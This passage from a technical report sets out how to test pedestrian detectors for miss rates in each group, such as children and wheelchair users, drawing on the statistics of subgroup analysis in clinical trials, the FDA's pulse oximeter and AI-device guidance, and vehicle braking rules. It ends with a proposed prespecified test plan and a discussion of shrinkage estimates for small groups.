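The user then rates the claim on a scale from very low credibility (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%). These percentages are rough, and nobody has checked them against later trials because researchers very rarely try to replicate a subgroup finding.

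Regulators take a more cautious view of unexpected harm. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote its *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) for its assessors. Under the guideline, drug companies sort groups into "key" ones, where there is some reason to expect a different effect, and "exploratory" ones, where there is none. A company need not prove that the drug works in each key group separately, but it may not simply assume that it does. Because interaction tests have low power, EMA wants them run at a significance level above 5%, and it advises against correcting for multiple testing when the aim is to spot possible problems. A problem is more credible if it has a biological explanation or also appears in a second trial.

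The guideline also cites ICH E9, the international guidance on trial statistics, which recommends balancing the treatments within each hospital when a trial runs at several. Hospitals differ in their patients and care, much as test sites for vehicles differ in their streets and lighting.

Recent guidance keeps these principles. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the current reporting standard for randomised trials, recommends that authors list the groups they examined, explain why, and give the estimated difference between groups with a confidence interval, not just a p-value. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* describes a procedure in which writers of treatment guidelines normally reject a subgroup result unless the trial succeeded overall, the characteristic defining the subgroup was fixed before randomisation, and an interaction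 test found a meaningful difference.

### Why an interaction takes four times as many people

Brookes and colleagues found that detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect itself. To see why, suppose N patients are split equally between treatment and control, and their outcomes have variance σ².

1. The overall effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 patients each. Its variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.
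2. If the trial contains two equal subgroups, the effect within each rests on half as many patients, so its variance is 8σ²/N.
3. The interaction is the difference between those two effects. Their variances add up to 16σ²/N.

The interaction estimate has four times the variance of the overall effect estimate. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients, the trial needs 4N patients to estimate the interaction as precisely as it estimates the overall effect with N.

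The same arithmetic gives an ordinary trial's power to detect an interaction. If the trial has 80% power to detect the overall effect, the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so an interaction of the same size is 1.4 standard errors from zero and passes the usual threshold of 1.96 29% of the time. Brookes and colleagues got the same 29% in their simulations.

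Even the fourfold multiplier is optimistic, because it assumes an interaction as large as the overall effect, which means that one group benefits three times as much as the other. Detecting an interaction half that size would take 16 times as many patients as detecting the overall effect, and one a fifth of the size would take 100 times as many. Unequal groups increase the number further. If the smaller group makes up a fraction f of the patients, the fourfold multiplier becomes 1/(f(1 − f)), which is 11 for a group of 10% and 101 for a group of 1%.

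For detectors, the fourfold rule applies to only some questions. Comparing one detector's miss rates for children and adults involves just two rates, so testers can use the formula for comparing two groups, which requires a smaller sample. The fourfold rule applies when they ask whether a change to the software helps one group more than another, because that difference in benefit is an interaction. For example, when Wilson and colleagues gave darker-skinned people more weight in training, the score rose by 1.2 points more for them than for lighter-skinned people. With only 100 darker-skinned people in the test set, chance could easily have produced that difference.

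### How often trials follow the rules

Wang and colleagues reviewed a year of trials published in their own journal. Of the 59 that reported subgroup analyses, 68% left it unclear whether any of the analyses had been planned, and only 27% reported an interaction test for every analysis.

*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 cancer trials published from 2004 to 2020. Only 17% reported interaction tests, and only one corrected its subgroup analyses for multiplicity. Investigators in 55 trials claimed 101 differences between subgroups. Using the ICEMAN scale, Sherry and colleagues rated the credibility of none of these claims as high, 7 as moderate and 94 as low or very low. Investigators had definitely or probably predicted the direction of the difference for only 7 of the claims.

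Trials that missed their main goal ran about two more subgroup analyses on average than those that met it. They were also more likely to claim a subgroup difference without an interaction test. This suggests that some investigators were looking for a success to report, though a disappointing result is also a legitimate reason to look more closely.

One of these searches was in ARTIST, a trial that compared two treatments after stomach cancer surgery. It found no difference overall, but adding radiotherapy seemed to help patients whose cancer had reached their lymph nodes. A second trial, ARTIST 2, tested this in such patients and found no benefit. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a 2026 review of studies that pool patients' data from several trials, still reports an "urgent need" for more rigour, including predictions of the direction of subgroup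 differences and tests for interaction.

Detector studies would not score much better than medical trials on how they plan subgroup analyses. Li and colleagues ran their 24 main comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and their skin-tone finding disappeared when they revised the study.

### Why a safety certificate cannot presume similarity

Suppose a detector is tested in 300 encounters with each of 20 groups. It misses about 0.3% of people in most groups, but four of the 300 wheelchair users, or 1.3%. A reviewer who has learned from medical trials to distrust surprising subgroup results would be sceptical. Even if the true miss rate were 0.3% in every group, at least one group would have four or more misses 23% of the time. The reviewer might therefore put the result down to chance and estimate that the detector misses about 0.3% of wheelchair users, the same as in other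 groups.

The same data are compatible with a true miss rate of 3%, three times the limit, so the detector would rightly fail a test of the performance floor. The reviewer's caution protects patients from false discoveries in medical trials, but here it would let an unsafe system pass.

Part of the reason is that the more dangerous mistake is different in each case. In ISIS-2, wrongly believing that a group did not benefit was far more dangerous than wrongly believing that it did. With a detector, it is more dangerous to dismiss a real problem than to believe in a false one.

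The other reason is how likely the difference was to be real before the test. Burke (2015) compares a subgroup analysis to a diagnostic test, whose result nobody can interpret without an estimate of how common the disease is. With an interaction test that has 29% power and a 5% false positive rate, if one in ten suspected differences is real, a significant result is right 39% of the time, and a non-significant result lowers the chance that the difference is real from 10% to 8%. If eight in ten are real, a significant result is right 96% of the time, and a non-significant result lowers the chance from 80% to 75%.

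A detector is very unlikely to perform differently for people with different star signs, but it is likely to perform differently for children and adults, since all eight pedestrian detectors in the study by Li and colleagues missed children more often. For most other groups, nobody knows how likely a difference is. Doctors have some reason to expect a drug to have similar effects across groups, because people share much of their biology. A neural network learns from whichever images its developers collected, so there is no comparable reason to expect it to recognise a person in a powered wheelchair as reliably as a man in a coat.

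Medical researchers and regulators warn against using their rules for subgroup analyses to show that groups are alike. Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN to assess claims that a difference exists, and they note that claims of no difference would require other criteria. EMA accepts statistical methods that pull extreme subgroup results towards the average as a way to temper a result that looks too good, but not as a reason to dismiss a group that did worse than average.

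Schiel (2025) says in slides on the EMA guideline that randomisation protects subgroups in trials, because chance decides which patients within each group receive the drug. Detector tests lack this protection because they compare groups defined by traits such as wheelchair use or age, which can't be assigned at random. If the wheelchair users in a test crossed farther from the car than other people, the disparity in detection would partly reflect distance. A performance floor avoids comparing groups, but it works only if each group's encounters in the test resemble the ones it has on real roads.

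### What detector testers can do that doctors cannot

Drug companies usually choose a trial's size to detect the overall effect, and the EMA generally wants the mix of patients to reflect the people who have the disease. As a result, trials include few patients from small groups. Detector testers can recruit as many wheelchair users as they need, so they have less excuse for an inconclusive result.

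Testers can also run two versions of the software on the same recordings, whereas a doctor can't treat the same heart attack both with and without aspirin. Suppose the old version misses 2% of a group and the new one misses 1%. To detect the improvement with 90% power, testers would need about 6,200 encounters if they used different people for each version (3,100 per version). With the same recordings, they would need only about 1,040 if the new version finds everyone the old one found, or about 2,090 if half of the people the new version misses were found by the old one.

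A replayed recording is valid only up to the moment when the new software would have changed the car's speed or direction, because after that the camera would have seen something else. This limit matters little when testing whether the detector finds people before the car has to brake. The larger risk is that developers who reuse the recordings will gradually adapt the software to them.

Replication is also much easier in AI testing. Checking a surprising result from a drug trial may take years and thousands of patients, but testers who find four misses in 300 can record more wheelchair users the following month.

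### Why developers should still commit to a plan

Prespecification is still needed despite these advantages, because a developer who can choose the groups after seeing the results can hide a failure. Collecting plenty of data on every group reduces the risk of chance findings, but it doesn't prevent this kind of selection.

Suppose a detector misses 3% of children under six and 0.2% of older ones. If the developer reports a single "under 18" group, and a tenth of its members are under six, the group's miss rate is 0.48%. The detector would pass a test of 2,546 encounters more than nine times in ten, even though it misses three times as many young children as the limit allows.

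A developer could also test at a low confidence threshold, which gives fewer misses, and then sell cars that use a higher one to avoid needless braking.

Anyone who claims that a system is safe should therefore have to prespecify the analyses behind that claim, but anyone should be free to report an unplanned finding that a system may be dangerous. EMA similarly does not let a company dismiss a bad result merely because nobody planned to look for it. *Subgroup analysis in clinical trials* describes a good precedent from BARI, a trial of two treatments for blocked heart arteries. Patients with diabetes unexpectedly died almost twice as often after angioplasty as after bypass surgery, and the US National Institutes of Health issued an alert to doctors.

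This asymmetry will produce false alarms. They are acceptable when checking one means recording more people, though a manufacturer waiting to sell a car will be less willing to accept the delay.

### An analysis plan for the 20 groups

The following plan applies these lessons to the detector that must miss fewer than 1% of people in each of 20 groups. The developer and an independent laboratory sign the plan before recording anyone. It first lists the groups, the reason for choosing each one and the expected result.

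| Groups | Reason | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 6, 6 to 12, and 13 to 17 | All eight research detectors missed children more often | Missed more often than adults |
| Adults under 150 cm tall; adults over 75 | Short people occupy fewer pixels, and older people may walk with their legs closer together | Missed more often |
| Users of manual wheelchairs, powered wheelchairs, walking frames, and crutches or sticks | The aid may hide their legs, and few studies have measured their miss rates | Missed more often |
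| People with a white cane or guide dog | They may not see the car coming | None |
| People with lighter, medium and darker skin | Earlier results conflict | None |
| Women; men | Six of eight research detectors missed women more often at night | Women missed more often at night |
| People in reflective workwear, in all-dark clothing, and in long garments | Two cars did not slow down for a reflective mannequin, dark clothes give little contrast at night, and long garments hide the legs | Missed more often |
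| People pushing prams; people carrying large objects | The object may hide part of the body | Missed more often |

The predictions matter if someone later claims that one group fares worse than another, because a difference that the testers predicted is more credible than one they noticed afterwards. The predictions do not affect the pass rule.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One encounter per person. It is a miss if the detector has not found the person by the time the car would have to start braking. |
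| Limit | A true miss rate below 1% in every group. |
| Sample | 1,800 people per group, a quarter of them at night, with at most five from each group per site per day. Each person counts only towards the group for which the laboratory recruited them. |
| Software | The version and confidence threshold that the cars will use. |
| Uncertain labels | If it is unclear whether someone belongs to a group, a miss counts and a detection does not. |
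| Unusable recordings | Each one counts as a miss. |
| Pass rule | At most nine misses in each of the 20 groups. |
| Test data | The laboratory keeps all recordings sealed until it has published the result. |
| If any group fails | No certificate. A new attempt needs new people in all 20 groups. |

The sample size is based on the assumption that a pilot study estimated the detector's true miss rate at about 0.2%. A detector with that miss rate has about a 92% chance of passing in all 20 groups. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has about a 59% chance of passing in a single group and almost no chance of passing in all 20, so its developer should improve it or pay for a larger test.

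The plan allots half of the 5% risk of false certification to the first attempt and keeps the rest for later ones. With at most nine misses allowed, this requires about 1,705 independent encounters per group. The plan uses 1,800 to allow for a slight correlation (up to about 0.013) between people recorded at the same site on the same day. The 20 groups therefore require 36,000 people in total. If the laboratory records 100 people a day at each site, five from each group, ten cars at ten sites would need 36 days.

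Counting each person towards only one group wastes data, but it avoids distorting the results for men and women. If the 7,200 people with wheelchairs, frames, crutches or sticks also counted as men or women, mobility aids would be far more common in those two groups than on real streets.

For the same reason, the night-time share should match the share of travel that happens at night, and the figure of a quarter is a placeholder. The plan supports a claim about this mix of day and night, not about night alone.

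Recruitment avoids most labelling problems, because people can state their own age and parents can state their children's. Staff still have to decide whether, for example, a faded orange jacket counts as reflective workwear. They should do so without knowing whether the detector found the wearer, just as the ISIS-2 coordinator classified each death without knowing which treatment the patient received. The rule for uncertain labels then ensures that they never help the detector pass. A human drives the car in every encounter with a child.

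Sealing the data also has a precedent in ISIS-2, where an independent committee reviewed the results during the trial but the people running it did not know them. Once the laboratory has published its result, it can give the recordings to the developer for training, since no later test will use them.

Suppose the detector passes in 19 groups but misses 14 of the 1,800 powered-wheelchair users. That miss rate of 0.8% is under the 1% limit, but its upper confidence bound is over. The laboratory reports that the test did not show the detector to be safe for this group. With 26 or more misses, it would report good evidence that the true miss rate is above 1%. Either way, the developer gets no certificate and may not add more wheelchair users to the same test. A second attempt can use only half of the remaining risk, or 1.25%, so with nine misses allowed it needs about 1,940 new people in every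 group.

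## What do current rules for medical devices and vehicles require?

American draft guidance on pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, comes closest to a standard for testing a safety device group by group. Manufacturers would test at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and show that the device's average error hardly differs across skin tones. The guidance is not final, and few manufacturers showed signs of following its weaker predecessor. Car regulators require much less. Their braking tests use one or two standard mannequins and a handful of runs, and none limits how often a car may miss pedestrians in each group.

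### How skin pigment affects a pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two colours in different proportions from blood that doesn't, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs some of the light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, showed that pigment makes the red signal change less as oxygen changes. Oximeters therefore tend to read too high in people with dark skin when their oxygen is low, which is when accuracy matters most.

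The light source may be part of the problem. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, ordinary LED oximeters read progressively higher on people with dark skin as their oxygen levels fell, while a prototype that used lasers showed almost no difference.

*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, summarises the best-known hospital figures, which come from a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In that study, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had a true oxygen saturation below 88% while their oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%.

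In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour with an optical instrument because race is a crude substitute for it. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's health service had supplied to covid patients at home, comparing the readings with blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients. For the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin, depending on the device.

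A difference of a point or so matters because people act on thresholds. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. On the worst device, the gap between dark and light skin was 35 percentage points.

For example, suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and the oximeter's random error has a standard deviation of two points. With no systematic error, the reading exceeds 94% about 16% of the time. If skin pigment raises every reading by 1.5 points, the figure rises to 40%.

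Testers of pedestrian detectors could make the same mistake by comparing average confidence scores between groups. If many wheelchair users score just above the threshold at which the car reacts, a small drop in their average score could mean many more misses, so it is safer to count the misses directly.

In the English study, these oximeters also gave fewer false alarms on darker skin. At high saturations, where they read too low, darker skin made their readings more accurate. Martin and colleagues object to the "simplistic view" that oximeters work worse on dark skin. But fewer false alarms don't help a patient whose low oxygen goes unnoticed.

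The size of the effect outside intensive care is still uncertain. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the bias worse. Martin and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of about 400 patients each. One found larger errors with darker skin, and the other found no effect. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) did not demonstrate a skin-tone bias either. The bias varies between devices, so studies of different devices can disagree and all be correct.

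### Ten people, two of them with dark skin

The FDA has recommended since 2013 that manufacturers include people with dark skin when they test an oximeter. The usual study had about ten participants and 200 readings. The recommended minimum was two "darkly pigmented" participants or 15% of all participants, whichever was larger.

*Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, a report by a *Lancet Global Health* commission, points out that the FDA left manufacturers to define dark skin and that two people are too few to detect a difference. The FDA has acknowledged that these studies were not designed to detect such a difference, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of hospital studies.

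Suppose, for illustration, that individuals' average errors vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. When testers compare two people with dark skin and eight with lighter skin, the standard error of the difference is:

1.5 × √(1/2 + 1/8) ≈ 1.2 points

An ordinary test for differences would then detect a true gap of 1.5 points only about a quarter of the time.

The test of overall accuracy would not have caught the problem either. Manufacturers report the root mean square error, which combines systematic and random error into one number, and the usual limit is three points. Suppose an oximeter has a random error of two points and no systematic error for eight of the ten participants. It could read five points too high for the other two and still only just reach the limit:

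√(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × (2² + 5²)) = 3.0

Few manufacturers seem to have followed even this modest recommendation. *Sleep Review* reports that Kadija Ferryman and colleagues, in a study published in *JAMA*, searched 767 summaries of FDA-cleared oximeters for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. At least one term appeared in 17 of 412 summaries (4%) from before the recommendation and in 67 of 268 (25%) from 2016 onwards.

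This is an imperfect measure of compliance. A manufacturer may have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary, and a summary that mentions ethnicity doesn't prove the test was adequate. But a doctor choosing an oximeter could not tell from the other 75% whether anyone had tested the device on people with dark skin. Ferryman concluded that the results "underscore the limits of voluntary guidance alone".

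FDA clearance doesn't guarantee accuracy for the average user, either. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* covered four FDA-cleared devices, and only two met the three-point limit when independent researchers tested them on volunteers with a wide range of skin tones.

### What the 2025 draft asks for

In January 2025, the FDA published a much more demanding draft replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). As before, healthy adults in a laboratory breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff compare the oximeter's readings with blood samples. The draft changes who takes part and what the manufacturer has to show.

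| | Usual study under the 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 10 | At least 150 |
| Paired readings | About 200 | At least 3,000, with 20 or more per person |
| People with dark skin | Two, or 15% if more | At least 25% in each of three skin-tone groups |
| How staff judge skin tone | Not specified | A ten-step colour scale and an optical instrument |
| Limit on the gap between groups | None | Yes, with statistical confidence |

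Staff match each person's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a printed chart of ten shades, then sort people into three groups (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10). With 150 participants, each group needs at least 38 people. Each group must also be at least 40% male and at least 40% female, and contribute at least 30% of the readings.

A colour chart depends on the eye of the person holding it, so staff also measure lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*) with an instrument. From these they calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), which is lower for darker skin:

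ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

At least half of the people in the darkest group must have an angle of −50° or less. This stops a manufacturer from filling the group with people who barely qualify for it. A developer of a pedestrian detector could do something similar by filling an "under 18" group with teenagers. None of the pedestrian datasets with skin-tone labels has a comparable safeguard. Nobody could measure the angle from a distant figure in a street photograph, but testers who recruit volunteers could measure it directly.

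The oximeter then has to pass three tests:

1. Its root mean square error over all participants is below three points.
2. The largest difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups is below 3.5 points when true saturation is 70–85%, and below 1.5 points when it is above 85%.
3. The same two limits hold for the difference in average error that goes with a 100-degree change in ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin.

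The FDA wants the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within each limit, so the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. The oximeter must pass all three tests, so no correction for multiple testing is needed (an intersection-union rule). The agency also recommends at least 80% power for each test and tells manufacturers to keep every participant in the analysis, including those with missing or invalid readings.

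### What the draft's limits can and cannot detect

If individuals' average errors again have a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group, the standard error of the gap between two groups of 38 people is 0.34 points. The upper end of the confidence interval is then about 0.67 points above the observed gap, so the oximeter meets the 1.5-point limit for this comparison only if the observed gap is below about 0.83 points.

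| True gap between the two groups | Chance of passing with 38 people per group | Chance of passing with 152 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 83% | Over 99% |
| 1.0 point | 31% | 83% |
| 1.5 points | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The draft is therefore good at stopping devices with a gap of 1.5 points or more. A device with a gap of one point will probably fail with the smallest study but can pass if the study is four times as large.

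The old ten-person study could not have met this limit whatever its result, because its confidence interval would be about 4.6 points wide and the permitted range, from −1.5 to +1.5, is three points wide. A 2025 draft of the international standard calls for at least 24 participants, six of them in the lightest categories and six in the darkest. Comparing six people with six would give an interval 3.4 points wide, which is also wider than the permitted range.

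Martin and colleagues doubt that 1.5 points is small enough and suggest that regulators may need stricter limits. The gaps they measured between typical dark and light skin were no larger than 1.5 points, yet one device missed low oxygen far more often in patients with dark skin. Two details weaken this criticism somewhat. The draft requires proof that the gap is below the limit, so most devices with gaps close to 1.5 points would fail. Also, their typical dark and light patients were only 90 degrees of ITA apart, so a gap of 1.5 points between them would be about 1.7 points over 100 degrees if the gap grew in proportion to the difference in ITA. The worst of the five devices might therefore fail. But devices with gaps of 0.6 or 0.8 points could well pass, and the FDA would not require their makers to report how often the devices miss low oxygen in each group.

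A second weakness is that the draft limits the error over everyone and the gap between groups, but not the error within each group. Suppose an oximeter has a random error of two points and no systematic error for most people, but reads three points too high for the darkest group at low saturations and one point too high at higher ones. If the darkest group supplies 30% of the readings and half of all readings are at low saturations, the overall error is about 2.3 points, which is within the three-point limit. With enough participants, the gaps of three points and one point pass too. Yet the error for people with dark skin and low oxygen is 3.6 points, which would be unacceptable if it applied to everyone. Requiring every group to meet the three-point limit would fix this.

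The tests also use healthy volunteers with good circulation, who are not the patients who most need an accurate reading, and manufacturers are to exclude people whose skin tone is uneven where the sensor sits. The FDA acknowledges that tests on adults may not be enough for young children, and recommends extra blood samples from newborns and other children when a device is meant for them. Tests of a pedestrian detector on volunteers crossing an empty track may likewise not show how well it works on real roads.

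The sample sizes used for oximeters would be too small for pedestrian detection. An oximeter gives a numerical error every time, so 38 people are enough to estimate an average. A good detector rarely misses anyone, and even if it detects all 38 people, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 7.6%. Pedestrian detection can still use the same structure, with minimum numbers in each group, an objective check on who belongs to it, and limits that the manufacturer must prove the device has met.

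### Still a draft

Neither this draft nor the FDA's draft on AI in medical devices, published the same day, was final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency put the AI guidance among its top priorities for the following twelve months and the pulse oximeter guidance on a second list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. Even the final versions will be recommendations, and manufacturers will be free to satisfy the law in other ways. Given what happened after 2013, their effect will depend largely on whether FDA reviewers reject applications that ignore them.

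### What the FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers any medical device that uses AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. The agency wants to see subgroup results because a good average can hide a poor result in one group. It says AI devices are especially prone to unexpected differences between groups because they learn relationships from data, and people may not be able to inspect those relationships.

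The FDA recommends that developers report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease type, hospital and equipment, such as the brand of camera. Developers who lack this information should explain why the evidence is adequate without it.

Developers largely decide how many people from each group to include in a study. Only developers who make a specific claim about a subgroup need a study with enough statistical power for that subgroup. Others should include "reasonable numbers" of patients so that the results are meaningful.

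For example, suppose the developer of a pedestrian detector tests 2,546 encounters, about 127 for each of the 20 groups, and claims only that the overall miss rate is below 1%. If the detector misses 5% of wheelchair users and 0.3% of everyone else, it passes the overall test about 85% of the time.

The subgroup results would probably reveal a failure that bad, since the detector would miss about six of the 127 wheelchair users. A smaller failure could easily go unnoticed. If the detector misses 2% of a group, twice the 1% limit, it has a 28% chance of missing at most one person in 127. The reported miss rate would then be 0.8% or zero. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the group's miss rate would be 2.3%.

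This rule gives developers a financial reason to say nothing about subgroups. It would suit cars even less than medical software, because pedestrians can't choose which cars drive past them. The FDA warns that telling users about a serious risk to some patients may not be enough to control that risk.

The agency says that data from one hospital is generally not enough and that at least three hospitals in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. The test data should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Three sites would be very few for a detector, because streets, weather and lighting vary so much.

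According to an appendix on statistics, developers should fix the study plan and pass criteria before they begin, keep the test data away from the model's builders, and compare a confidence limit, not just the observed result, with the performance goal. The FDA normally uses two-sided 95% intervals, so a detector with a 1% limit would need 368 encounters without a miss instead of 299. When several images come from one patient, the calculation must account for the correlation between them.

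Like Chen and colleagues, the FDA recommends counting discarded images as failures. In its example, two phone apps use the same model to diagnose skin disease, but one looks more accurate, perhaps only because it rejects more photographs. Blurred or dark images that a detector ignores need to be counted the same way, especially if it ignores them more often for some groups.

The agency also encourages developers to plan how they will monitor a device after it goes on sale, because its performance can change as patients and equipment change.

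### Braking tests for cars

Car regulators test whether a vehicle stops, which matters more to a pedestrian than a detector's score does. But they don't test with enough kinds of people or often enough.

The most important American rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2024. It requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029 and includes tests with pedestrians. An industry group challenged the rule in court in January 2025. Europe already requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians, and UN Regulation 152 sets the test. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, tests cars in a wider set of scenarios, but manufacturers have no legal duty to pass them.

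| Test | Pedestrians | Runs | What counts as a pass | Limit on misses by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Standard 127 | Adult mannequin by day and night; child mannequin by day | No fixed number | No contact | None |
| UN Regulation 152 | Pedestrian dummy crossing the road | Two for each speed and load, with a third if one fails | No contact at lower speeds, a slower impact at higher ones | None |
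| Euro NCAP | Adult and child mannequins | Usually one at each speed | Points for avoiding the mannequin or slowing down | None |

None of these standard tests uses a mannequin in a wheelchair or with a walking frame. The child mannequin represents someone of about six or seven, so no mannequin represents a toddler. The mannequins wear ordinary dark clothes, so a car could pass and still fail to slow down for reflective clothing, as two cars did in the American insurers' test. Euro NCAP revised its protocols for 2026 to vary its standard scenarios more, but varying speed or position does not test how a car responds to different kinds of people.

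The American standard does have one feature worth copying, which is that a car must avoid the child mannequin as well as the adult one. A perfect record with the adult can't make up for hitting the child. For these two figures, the standard works like a performance floor with an intersection-union rule. If NHTSA added a wheelchair user, every new car would have to avoid that figure too. Under Euro NCAP's points system, by contrast, a manufacturer can make up for a poor result with the child by scoring well elsewhere.

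The US standard uses a child dummy only in a daytime test, in which the dummy runs out from behind parked cars. This is a hard test, but it doesn't cover a small figure in poor light. The research on detectors can't fill that gap, because Li and colleagues had only 71 children in their night-time data.

NHTSA also rates how badly a car injures the people it hits. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced in September 2026 that 102 models from ten manufacturers had met the new criteria. Engineers strike the bonnet and windscreen area with adult and child headforms, and the front of the car with artificial legs. These tests consider children separately and will probably save lives, but they begin at the moment of impact, so a car could pass all of them with no pedestrian detection. The same ratings programme evaluates pedestrian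 emergency braking separately, and a buyer who sees only that a car has passed for "pedestrian protection" could easily confuse the two.

### What a few successful runs prove

The zero-failure formula gives the upper confidence bound on a car's failure rate after a series of successful runs.

| Successful runs, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
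| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

The UN regulation normally requires two successful runs at each speed and load, which isn't enough to rule out a car that would hit the dummy three times out of four. Allowing a third run weakens the test further. A car that hits the dummy in half of all runs has a 25% chance of avoiding it twice in a row, but a 50% chance of avoiding it twice in up to three runs. Such a car would rarely pass the whole series, though, because the regulation also fails any car that hits the pedestrian dummy, or doesn't slow enough, in more than 10% of runs.

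Eleven runs would cover every speed from 10 to 60 km/h in steps of five. Even if the car avoids the mannequin every time and we treat those speeds as a random sample of the range, the failure rate could still be as high as 24%.

These bounds understate the evidence from track tests in one respect. They treat each run as an independent random trial, but braking in controlled conditions is fairly repeatable. A car that stops for a mannequin from 60 km/h will almost certainly stop for the same mannequin from 30 km/h. American manufacturers also certify their own cars, and NHTSA may buy one and test it at any speed in the range. A company that wants to be sure of passing therefore needs a design that works with a margin, and will probably do many more runs privately than the regulator does.

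Even a thousand track-test runs with the same mannequin would provide little evidence of how well a vehicle detects people who look different. A track test is best seen as a check for a basic ability, such as stopping for a child who runs out from behind a car. It can identify a vehicle that lacks this ability, but it can't show that misses are rare.

### Rules for automated vehicles

Tests with a few fixed scenarios are even less suitable for a self-driving vehicle, which has to handle every situation a driver would meet. Regulators have responded by asking manufacturers for an argument, usually called a safety case, that the vehicle is safe enough.

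The UN's rules on automated driving set the standard of a competent human driver. The manufacturer submits a safety case, the authorities audit how the company manages safety and test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and the company reports on the vehicle's performance once it is in use. Unlike the rules for a braking test, the UN's rules don't set a number of runs that every vehicle must complete or specify one mannequin that it must avoid. The framework allows for evidence on each group of pedestrians, because an authority could refuse a safety case that doesn't cover wheelchair users. But the authority or the manufacturer would have to set a miss-rate limit for each group.

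Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is even more general. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. They then decide whether to authorise each type of vehicle, and must monitor how authorised vehicles perform. The Act does not specify mannequins, numbers of test runs or a statistical pass mark, and the principles were still in draft when the government consulted on them in 2026.

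Both aims in the Act concern overall safety, so RoSPA's warning about totals that hide differences between groups matters. Equality law separately requires British ministers to consider how their decisions affect disabled people, among others. That duty could lead them to ask for results by group, but it does not require them to ensure any particular miss rate.

The wording of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to what is needed. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems must document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on which they intend the system to be used. Their training and test data must also have suitable statistical properties for those groups. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for each group or a minimum number of people to test, so a developer could comply by documenting a poor result. Still, requiring car makers to publish or even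 just record a separate miss rate for children would go further than current rules do.

Like most of the Act's high-risk requirements, these duties do not apply directly to cars. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI used for safety. Whether pedestrians benefit will depend on how the Commission does this and on how the phrase "on which" is interpreted. A car maker could argue that it intends the system to be used by drivers and passengers, and that a child crossing the road is not someone "on which" anyone uses it. To prevent that argument, vehicle rules would need to name the people outside the car.

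## How can groups too small to test alone be assessed?

Testers can estimate a small group's miss rate more accurately by also using data from other groups, which is called borrowing. Borrowing can halve the average error across groups. But it assumes that the small group resembles the others, and a safety test is supposed to find out whether it does. Testing with generated or simulated people raises the same problem. Borrowed evidence is useful for deciding which groups to test next, but it can't replace the 299 or more real encounters needed to pass a group at the 1% limit.

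### Two misses in 20 encounters

Suppose testers have recorded only 20 encounters with people in powered wheelchairs, and the detector missed the person in two of them. The observed miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% to 32%. Across all groups, the detector misses 1% of people.

The two misses may be partly bad luck. If the true rate were 1% in every group, there would be a 29% chance that at least one of 20 groups this small had two or more misses. A sensible estimate for the wheelchair users is therefore probably between 1% and 10%.

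Shrinkage produces such an estimate by pulling the group's own rate towards the overall rate. One simple version treats the overall rate as if it came from M earlier encounters with the group, of which the detector missed 1%:

estimated miss rate = (0.01 × M + 2) / (M + 20)

Testers choose M based on how much they think true miss rates differ between groups. If they think the groups are nearly alike, they set M high, and the 20 real encounters barely affect the estimate.

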